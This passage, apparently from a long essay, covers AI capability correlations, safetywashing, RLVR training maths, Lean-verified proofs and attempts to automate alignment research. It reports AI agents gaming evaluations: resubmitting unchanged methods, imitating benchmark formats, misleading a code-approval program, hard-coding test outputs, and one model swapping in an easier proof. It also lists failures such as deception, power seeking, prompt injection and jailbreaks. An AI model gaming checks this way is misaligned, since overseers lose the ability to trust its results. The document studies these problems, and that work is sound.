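These odds apply to a model picked at random from existing models. Nearly all developers train similar networks on overlapping collections of internet text, then train them further on the same popular skills. Few have tried to make a model bad at one subject while improving it at the rest.

Suppose every school in a country teaches both French and chemistry, and pupils who do well in one usually do well in the other. An inspector might calculate that only one pupil in 55,000 will be excellent but know no chemistry. If one school then drops chemistry, it will produce such pupils every year. The inspector's correlation was correct, but it described schools that all taught chemistry. In the equation, dropping the subject deliberately lowers *u*, and the bell curve doesn't show how far a deliberate change can lower it.

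However, the pupils might pick up some chemistry from physics lessons and library books. Whether a model can similarly pick up skills it wasn't taught depends on why capabilities correlate. Epoch AI contrasts two explanations. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer can only raise everything together. In a "contingent" world, skills are separate, but customers want them all and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claude-like dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world and developers' heavy spending on specialised training data as stronger evidence, though neither is conclusive.

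Developers can shape what a model is good at only if its capabilities can rise at least partly independently. If they rose entirely independently, though, training on proofs about software would help with little else, and developers would have to train each protective skill separately.

### What happens when researchers change the data

Researchers can measure transfer, the improvement in one skill caused by training on another, by training models that differ only in their data. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) compared pretraining on text alone with pretraining on mixtures of text and code, in models of 470 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Adding code improved reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 per cent and world knowledge by up to 4.2 per cent. These are relative gains, so a reasoning score of 50 would rise to about 54. Programming performance rose up to twelvefold.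 The twelvefold figure is exaggerated because a model that has seen almost no code starts near zero, but code clearly improved programming far more than it improved reasoning or world knowledge.

Transfer can also be negative. In *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) varied the proportion of code in the training data, once with the total amount of data fixed and once with the amount of ordinary language fixed. More code helped with mathematics and with tasks whose answers have a formal structure, but it could also make models worse at tasks that depend on grammar or on facts about the world. This seems to conflict with the gain in knowledge that Aryabumi and colleagues found. The quality and proportion of the code may explain the difference, since code can improve reasoning but also replace text that contains facts.

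Mathematics data has wider effects too. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) reports that a code model's scores rose on two broad sets of exam and reasoning questions after further training on mostly mathematical material. The training mixture also included some code and ordinary text, so mathematics may not account for the whole gain. The paper also found that models learned mathematics better if they had trained on code first.

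A developer who adds mathematics and code to make a model better at proof should therefore expect some improvement in general reasoning. In these experiments, the gains spread unevenly to other skills, and some skills did not benefit at all. That does not fit well with a purely deep world. However, the models were small by the standards of 2026, and a larger model might connect subjects that a smaller one does not. Reinforcement learning can also transfer skills, and experiments that filter a subject out of pretraining data test separability by removing data instead of adding it.

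### Which safety tests track capability

Some safety benchmarks may actually measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They calculated a capability score for each of 26 chat models from the first principal component of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which accounted for 71 per cent of the variance. They then correlated that score with results on safety benchmarks, arranged so that a higher result always meant a safer model, and treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

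| Test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, used in research on supervising strong AI | Understands long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives replies that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
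| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's view | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks closely tracked capability. A company could raise those scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, a practice called "safetywashing". The scores would probably have risen anyway, so they are poor evidence that the company has changed the order in which skills arrive.

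The result on moral judgement helps to distinguish capability from propensity. More capable models were better at recognising what is ethical but also more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measurement, because plausible arguments often failed to predict which tests would track capability. For example, resistance to older kinds of misleading text improved with capability, but resistance to jailbreaks hardly improved.

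Hendrycks and Mazeika had recommended calibration to safety researchers as part of truthfulness, but how closely it rises with general capability depends on how it is measured. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across language models. Lower Brier scores are better. Root-mean-square calibration error, which compares stated confidence with the actual rate of success, had a correlation of only 0.20. The Brier score also reflects how much the forecaster knows. A forecaster who always says 50 per cent and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who always says 90 per cent and is right nine times in ten, but on yes-or-no questions their Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09. A developer who wants better-calibrated forecasts without much more general capability should therefore track calibration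 error separately.

The most worrying correlation is the −0.88 for biology, though those for cybersecurity (−0.86) and chemistry (−0.81) are close. As models improved in general, they also learned more that could help with weapons, about as reliably as they learned anything else. But these correlations, too, come from models whose developers mostly hadn't tried to prevent this. They show what happens by default, and why developers are unlikely to limit such knowledge by leaving it alone while improving everything else.

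### How models can be uneven and still share one factor

AI models are "jagged", excellent at some tasks and poor at others that look easier. This is mostly compatible with the general factor, because the factor concerns differences between models, not between one model's skills. Suppose every model scores exactly 30 points lower in planning than in language. All of them are very uneven, yet the correlation between the two skills is a perfect 1. Rescaling each test to the same mean removes the 30-point gap before the analysis begins.

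The similar profiles in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* roughly fit this pattern, so uneven capabilities are weak evidence that developers can choose their models' profiles. The unevenness may only mean that models trained in the usual way learn language more easily than planning.

Models also differ somewhat in their relative strengths. If two skills each have a loading of 0.9 and their specific parts are independent, the correlation between them is 0.81, and about one model in ten will still be more than a standard deviation better at one than at the other. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) compares a benchmark of software repair with one of graduate-level science questions. Across 34 models from ten companies, the correlation is 0.72, but the line relating the two scores is five times as steep for Google's models as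 for DeepSeek's. With only three or four models per company on average, the individual slopes are uncertain, but they suggest that companies emphasise different skills. Anthropic changed the balance of skills more deliberately by leaving cyber tasks out of Claude Opus 5's later training, which produced uneven cyber scores.

To find out whether a developer has changed the shape of a model's skill profile, a tester can estimate *g* from other benchmarks and compare the model's score on the skill with the score that *g* predicts. Suppose a model is 2 standard deviations above average overall and the loading is 0.9. A virology score of 0.6 is above average but 1.2 below the expected 1.8, which puts *u* at about −2.8. A shortfall that large would occur by chance in about one model in 340, so the tester would have good reason to ask what the developer did differently and whether the virology test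 measured the model's full ability.

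## Training for skills that can be checked: mathematics, code and proof

A developer can strengthen a skill most cheaply through reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model for answers that a program accepts. RLVR suits mathematics, code and formal proof, and the last of these was one of the more clearly protective skills in the earlier comparison. RLVR therefore makes models' mix of skills somewhat safer without anyone intending it. But a program can just as easily check whether a cyberattack works, so RLVR can also strengthen offensive skills.

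### From the prompt to the weights

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, the checker *V* returns a reward *r* = *V*(*x*, *y*), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) state the goal as maximising the expected reward, which here is the share of the model's answers that the checker accepts.

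A common way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)) / std(*r*₁, …, *r*_G)

*A*ᵢ is the advantage of answer *i*, and std is the standard deviation. If 2 of 8 answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

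| Correct answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

When all eight answers get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. (A small constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero.) *RePO* (2025) describes this as a particular problem with tasks that are too easy or too hard. A model that never solves a certain kind of problem can't begin to learn it this way, so it must first gain some ability from pretraining or worked examples.

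Dividing by the standard deviation also gives the rare outcome a large weight, as the rows for 1 and 7 show. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias of the method. The exact numbers depend on how the standard deviation is computed. Dividing by 7 instead of 8 in that calculation, a convention *OR Else* (2026) also mentions, would change +1.73 to +1.62.

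The algorithm then turns advantages into changes in the weights. For each token it computes a ratio ρ, the token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. It tries to increase the average of

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*)

over all tokens. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, the algorithm gains nothing more from a token in a correct answer once that token has become 20 per cent more likely, and it stops pushing down a token in a wrong answer once that token is 20 per cent less likely. It works out how a small change in each weight would affect the average, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that increases it. The standard version, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, also subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from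 a reference copy. The updated model answers the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

Training gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so if a model makes two mistakes that cancel out and reaches the right number, training reinforces both mistakes. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that models rarely solved. On a hard set of competition problems, their RL-trained model answered six such problems correctly, but it produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for only four of them.

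### What can serve as a checker

*Cross-Domain Hybrid OPD for Generalizable Search Agents* (2026) uses three typical checkers. A simple rule compares a numerical answer with the known one. Code runs against test cases in an isolated environment. When a correct answer can take many forms, a second trained model checks whether the answer given means the same as the reference solution. Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs, allows stricter checking because a program verifies every step. The developer has to forbid extra axioms and the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a gap in the proof.

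Fast checkers matter because training requires so many judgements. Training on 100,000 prompts with eight answers each takes 800,000 judgements. A specialist who spent ten minutes on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 67 years.

Checkers also have to become more reliable as the problems get harder. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, only about 2 per cent of the accepted answers are wrong. If it is right 2 per cent of the time, about half of them are wrong, and training reinforces errors about as often as correct answers. This favours fields in which a program can mark even very hard work, above all formal proof. Few alignment experiments have an answer that a program could mark, and nobody can mark a forecast until the outcome is known.

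Developers try to extend the method with rubrics and model judges. A rubric for explaining a medicine might give two points for naming the main side effects and one for saying when to call a doctor. A judge model awards the points and GRPO uses the total as the reward, with no other change to the algorithm. But the model being trained learns whatever earns points, so if the judge tends to favour long or confident answers, the model will learn to write them, whether or not they help patients understand more.

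Ordinary tests have a similar weakness. A model that has seen the unit tests can write a program that passes them by recognising the test inputs and printing the expected outputs. Adding more tests or hiding them from the model makes this harder.

Even Lean can mislead people about what it has checked. In a small experiment reported in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a false argument for a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, and asked for a Lean version of the argument. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The model replied with a correct proof that used the right factorisation, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who took Lean's acceptance as approval of the original argument would have been wrong. Testing whether the code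 compiled had let the model substitute an easier task for the one it was given.

### How far the gains spread

A developer who wants a model that is strong in proof and weak elsewhere needs to know how much RLVR improves other skills. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open model, on mathematics alone. They trained one version with GRPO, rewarding it for correct answers, and another with supervised fine-tuning on solutions written by a larger model.

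| Average score on four tests | Before training | Fine-tuned on solutions | Trained by GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, code, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning (conversation, instructions) | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both methods improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount, but fine-tuning made it much worse at conversation and following instructions, while GRPO made it better at them. Huan and colleagues saw the same pattern in more than 20 published reasoning models. They attribute it to GRPO changing the model less, which is supported by measurements of the model's internal activity and word choices.

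Training on mathematics probably improves other reasoning less than the averages suggest. Most of the average gain comes from one planning test, on which the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4. Fine-tuning produced an equally large rise, so the base model may simply have failed to give its answers in the expected form. Without that test, GRPO's gain in other reasoning falls from 21 points to less than 10. Huan and colleagues also compute a transferability index, which is the average relative gain in another group of tests divided by the relative gain in mathematics. They report an index of about 80 per cent for other reasoning, but without the planning test it would be about 15 per cent.

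*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) documents the same problem with form. It describes training a model to find counterexamples to false theorems, with a separate checking program for each theorem. The base model scored only 13 per cent on a standard mathematics test, largely because it did not follow the answer template. Imitating examples raised the score to 55 per cent, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from imitation.

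Transfer between fields also depends on its direction. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares models trained on mathematics, code, general reasoning and SQL, a language for querying databases. It calculates lower bounds on accuracy, which are more conservative than test scores. In nine of the twelve combinations of training field and test field, the bound was higher than the base model's. Training on mathematics helped in every other field, but training on the other fields did little for mathematics, and SQL was the most isolated. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) also finds large differences between fields and proposes choosing training tasks that help many fields at once. A developer who wants a lopsided model could use the same estimates to choose tasks that help few other fields.

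Models may not need to train on mathematics to get better at it. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on ordinary chat prompts, with a reward model scoring the replies, improved mathematics and code nearly as much as RLVR on mathematics did. RLVR on mathematics did not do the same for open-ended questions, where answers improved further only with a reward model. The experiments used small models that answered in a single turn without extended reasoning, but they suggest that some of the gain in mathematics comes from drawing out a general ability to answer well, which many kinds of training could do.

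### Adding ability or drawing it out

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or makes its existing ones more reliable. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. The trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

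Suppose, for example, that a base model solves problem A in 2 per cent of attempts and problem B in 1 per cent. Training raises A to 50 per cent but leads the model to abandon the approach that occasionally worked on B. The average success rate on a first attempt rises from 1.5 to 25 per cent. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model has a 99 per cent chance of solving A and a 92 per cent chance of solving B, while the trained model is almost certain to solve A but never solves B.

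If Yue and colleagues are right, RLVR can't easily restore a skill that a developer has kept out of pretraining, which is encouraging for developers who want to filter dangerous material from the data. They found that distillation, training on a stronger model's answers, can introduce new patterns of reasoning. A developer who filters the data should therefore be careful about distilling from a model trained on unfiltered data.

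Their result is most secure for the kind of training done at the time. The models had at most 32 billion parameters, and one of the coding models had trained on only 12,000 problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do if the developer orders the tasks well. A base model also seems very unlikely to produce the mathematical results of 2026 in a few hundred attempts, though OpenAI did not say in its announcements of them how much of the ability came from reinforcement learning.

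### The mathematics of autumn 2026

In September 2026 Epoch AI declared Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, saturated. The best models solve nearly all of it, so it can no longer be used to distinguish between them. Companies have turned to problems that nobody has solved. On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The model used, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. It had attempted roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, so there was about one group of results for every eleven problems.

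A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the unchecked proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve.

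Two larger claims come with Lean proofs. In September OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. Bastounis and colleagues compared the Lean code with the written paper and found that they differ. One estimate in the paper assumes control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the code needs five and uses a different argument. They say the Lean code does not confirm the written proof, but they do not claim that the proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

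On 26 October the company announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption about how long certain logical puzzles must take to solve. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean proof establishes a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but still strong enough to refute the hypothesis. Two of the computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are helping to lead an independent review. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that experts had not reached a verdict by 7 November. On the same day as the disproof, the company also claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, a basis of particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Outsiders can't assess that proof because a committee of physicists is withholding all 1,147 pages until it is convinced.

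Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had instead found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. The errors of 2026 are different, and the models are much stronger. But people still need to judge which results are correct, new and worth having before counting them as evidence of skill.

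### What proof could do for safety

For safety, these skills are most useful for formally verified software. A programmer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do, and someone proves that the program meets it for every possible input, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Such proofs take a great deal of expert labour, and a model could help with it. OpenAI says its model found the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 16 October and checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. Proofs about software are often long and tedious rather than ingenious, so a model may not be as fast at them, but the check is equally strict.

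The gap between the Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code matters less for verified software than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, and they complain that some of OpenAI's papers are unreadable, but a hospital that runs a verified program only needs the theorem to be true. Bastounis and colleagues accept that a Lean proof establishes a statement if a person has translated the statement faithfully, however little the proof resembles anyone's written argument. The people responsible for the software therefore have to read the specification but can leave the proof to the checker.

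Models could also attach proofs to some of their own claims. A model that repairs a flaw in a program might prove that the new version gives the same output as the old one, except on inputs that triggered the flaw. This works only for claims that someone can state formally, and nobody knows how to write "this model will not deceive its users" as a theorem about the model's weights. Proofs also depend on assumptions. A proof about a medical device, for example, depends on assumptions about its sensors.

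It is easy to write the wrong specification. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts patients by urgency, and specifies that the output must be in order. A program that returns an empty list satisfies this. The hospital can add that the output must contain the same patients as the input, but the program may still take an hour or rely on a poor measure of urgency. Someone has to think of each of these problems and add a requirement that rules it out.

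Letting a model translate people's wishes into specifications would not remove the difficulty. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, and that the task is harder than the halting problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Because this result is about all possible texts, people can still check a particular specification, just as programmers regularly prove that a particular program stops. But letting the same model write the specification and the proof would be unwise, especially if training rewards it for every proof that Lean accepts, because the easiest way to earn that reward is to specify very little.

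A developer can avoid this by having people settle the specifications before the model starts. In the public Lean benchmark for AI systems, people similarly review each new problem before a program checks the submitted solutions. Models could still help the reviewers by looking for programs that meet a draft specification but do something foolish, such as returning the empty list. RLVR can train models to search for these counterexamples because the checker can confirm that the foolish program meets the specification. The hospital then decides whether the program's behaviour is acceptable.

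## Training for alignment research

Programs can grade some parts of alignment research, much as they grade mathematics and code in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), but experts disagree about what a good answer would look like on other parts. To stop a model from deceiving its users, for example, researchers have to find situations where it does so, propose a training method that might help, run the experiments, and judge the argument that the method will still work on a stronger model.

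| Task | Possible score | What the score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Running experiments | Whether the code runs and a second run gives the same result | Whether the experiment was worth running |
| Finding failures | Confirmed examples of bad behaviour | Failures that nobody has found |
| Proposing methods | Improvement on benchmarks after training | Failures without a benchmark |
| Judging conceptual arguments | Experts' opinions | Mistakes that the experts share |

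In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the difficulty of evaluating alignment research as one of the main reasons automating it could fail. He wants AI systems that do this research as well as the best human experts. He expects experimental work to be easier to automate because experiments give clearer feedback than arguments, and he hopes progress on experimental work will help with the conceptual problems.

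The conceptual work may matter most because the other results depend on it. If a new training method halves how often a model lies on a benchmark, the model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Further experiments can help decide between these explanations, but eventually the developer has to argue that its findings will hold for a stronger model it hasn't tested. If that argument is wrong, the stronger model can be dangerous even if every experiment was sound.

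In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues expect that even if AI agents don't deliberately sabotage their research, hard-to-supervise tasks will lead to systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A developer would then become confident it had aligned a model when it hadn't. Extra reviewers help only if they make different mistakes. If five independent reviewers each overlook a certain flaw 20 per cent of the time, all five will overlook it about once in 3,000 cases. Five copies of one model with the same blind spot might all overlook it 20 per cent of the time.

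A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* points out that a company can ultimately judge its capability research by revenue, while people can evaluate alignment only with their own fallible judgement. A company can also recover from a failed attempt to make a model more capable. The commenter suspects that capability research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment.

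### Ten failures that benchmarks can measure

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how much AI agents can do in alignment research when results can be scored. The study, largely from Anthropic, covered ten failures, and for each one the agents had to repair a small open model.

| Failure | Behaviour the agents tried to reduce |
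|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a harmful request disguised by a special prompt |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data or tool output |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | Stating something it privately knows to be false, under pressure |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a given source doesn't support |
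| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the answer |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without signalling what it doesn't know |

Five agents, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, starting from a literature survey. An agent would propose a method, describe it in a short paper, train the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and post the result where the other four could build on it. The agents were not allowed to train on benchmark data or copy a stronger model's behaviour.

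The score on each benchmark is the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result that a method closes. Raising the result from 40 to 70 per cent closes half of a 60-point gap, so it scores 0.5. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks. A method that scores 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1 on three benchmarks gets 0.29 overall, and a zero on any benchmark makes the overall score zero. A separate check disqualified any method that clearly lowered the model's results in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

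For all ten failures, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues tried selected methods on models up to 4.7 times as large and tested the results with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The improvements held in nearly every case. But when the agents worked against only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so the agents' success depended on people having already built several good tests of the same failure.

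Chen and colleagues used such scores only to guide agents that were already trained. Using them as the reward in reinforcement learning, to train a model for alignment research, would be slow. Each attempt would need a half-hour training run to score, so eight attempts at each of 10,000 prompts would take 40,000 hours of chip time, whereas a program can check a mathematical answer almost instantly. Failures that appear only during days of unsupervised work would take far longer to score. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability.

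Training on these scores could also encourage cheating. Of 1,601 proposed methods, Chen and colleagues caught 39 that involved it. In 26 cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case random variation raised its score. Other agents imitated the format of a benchmark or tried to mislead the program that approved their code. None of these became a reported method, but the agents made little effort to avoid detection, and a model rewarded for high scores might learn to hide its cheating better.

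In a trial closer to a company's real work, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, that version scored 65 per cent on a Petri audit of the ten failures, and the released model scored 72 per cent. However, Sonnet had optimised against the same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training, so a developer could not safely replace the usual process with this one.

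### The comparison with human researchers

The 28 human participants had worked on technical AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to devise a method, and together they supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

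Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and revise their ideas, while the people could not. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. Even if 150 methods were equally good, measurement errors with a standard deviation of 3 points would make the highest-scoring one look about 8 points better than it was. The geometric mean also penalizes first drafts, since the score falls to zero if any one benchmark does not improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have had better ideas.

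The study is better evidence that agents can search for promising methods cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, plus the cost of the chips. Eight hours of a participant's time cost $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people should choose or build the benchmarks, let agents find promising methods, and then refine those methods themselves.

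They also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from, and these did no better than 30 runs without one. But every run began with the same survey of human research, so the agents may still need human ideas. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a published one.

### Questions without a score

Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse when it had no numerical score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how well people can control them, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. For each question, an agent had six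 days, $3,000 of model use and additional chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results.

They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections. The agents had managed all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers, but the agents abandoned these ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When automated reviewers criticised the design of the research, the agents mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, on one of the two questions failed in much the same way.

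Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approaches. But bias probably doesn't explain the rejections, because the automated reviewers found many of the same faults. Stronger models have come out since, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Automated reviews might one day provide the score that open-ended research lacks. In fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. But both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have produced the same result. Before training a model on such reviews, a developer would need to check whether the reviewer accepts good papers.

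### The same skills speed up capability research

The main objection to training a model for alignment research is that the model would also learn to make models more capable. *Automated AI R&D and AI alignment* describes many alignment tasks as ordinary software and machine-learning engineering, such as debugging complex code and finding good training data. If someone replaced the deception benchmarks in the Anthropic study with programming benchmarks and kept most of the set-up, the agents would look for ways to make a model better at programming. Kirgis and colleagues list a similar benchmark, PostTrainBench, on which agents try to improve a model's performance on question-answering tests.

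The capability check in the Anthropic study would not limit the agents' skill even if it also rejected methods that made the repaired model more capable, because an agent that practises finding training methods for honesty is also practising how to find training methods in general.

AI already seems to be speeding up capability research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). METR attributed much of the acceleration to help from AI.

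Some AI companies argue that safety research needs capable models. An analysis of 521 papers and blog posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025 tested this claim. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how much each work's central result depended on frontier capability, and could classify 477. It judged that only 13, or 2.7 per cent, needed a frontier model. Another 33 per cent benefited from more capable models but did not need the most advanced ones, and 64 per cent used weaker models or none. Among the most cited quarter, 7.3 per cent needed a frontier model. None of the 43 works of theory needed one, while most of the work on evaluations benefited from stronger models.

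These figures weaken the claim that safety research generally has to wait for better models. As the analyst acknowledges, they cannot show what would have happened if capabilities had advanced more slowly, because the analysis only describes what researchers published. It also leaves out unpublished work inside frontier companies, where dependence on the newest models is likely to be greatest. The ratings are also rough. They matched the analyst's own in only five of the ten cases checked by hand, although each disagreement was by one level and none involved the frontier-dependent category.

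The analysis also provides little evidence about AI systems as researchers. It rates whether a result depended on advanced models, and people did nearly all the work it covers. A developer could test the objection directly by training one copy of a model on alignment research and another on unrelated tasks, then comparing how well they do capability research. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues ran this experiment.

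### Ordering uses instead of skills

If developers can't separate skill at alignment research from skill at capability research, they can still decide which one a new model works on first. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* calls this the "differential use" of frontier AI labour for safety. The model may be equally good at both, but for a time the company uses it only for alignment research. This restricts access to a skill without changing what the model is good at.

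Anthropic announced a small trial of the idea on 30 November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). Amodei argues that AI companies need to slow down, though he still rejects a complete pause. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, but alignment, security and other safety work may go ahead. Amodei presents the measure as an experiment, and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not made it a permanent commitment.

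He would like the law to require every frontier company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, with an exemption for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. If a company trained a new frontier model every 13 weeks, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of capability research for about 15 per cent of the time, and a 90-day wait for almost all of it. Capability researchers could still use the previous model.

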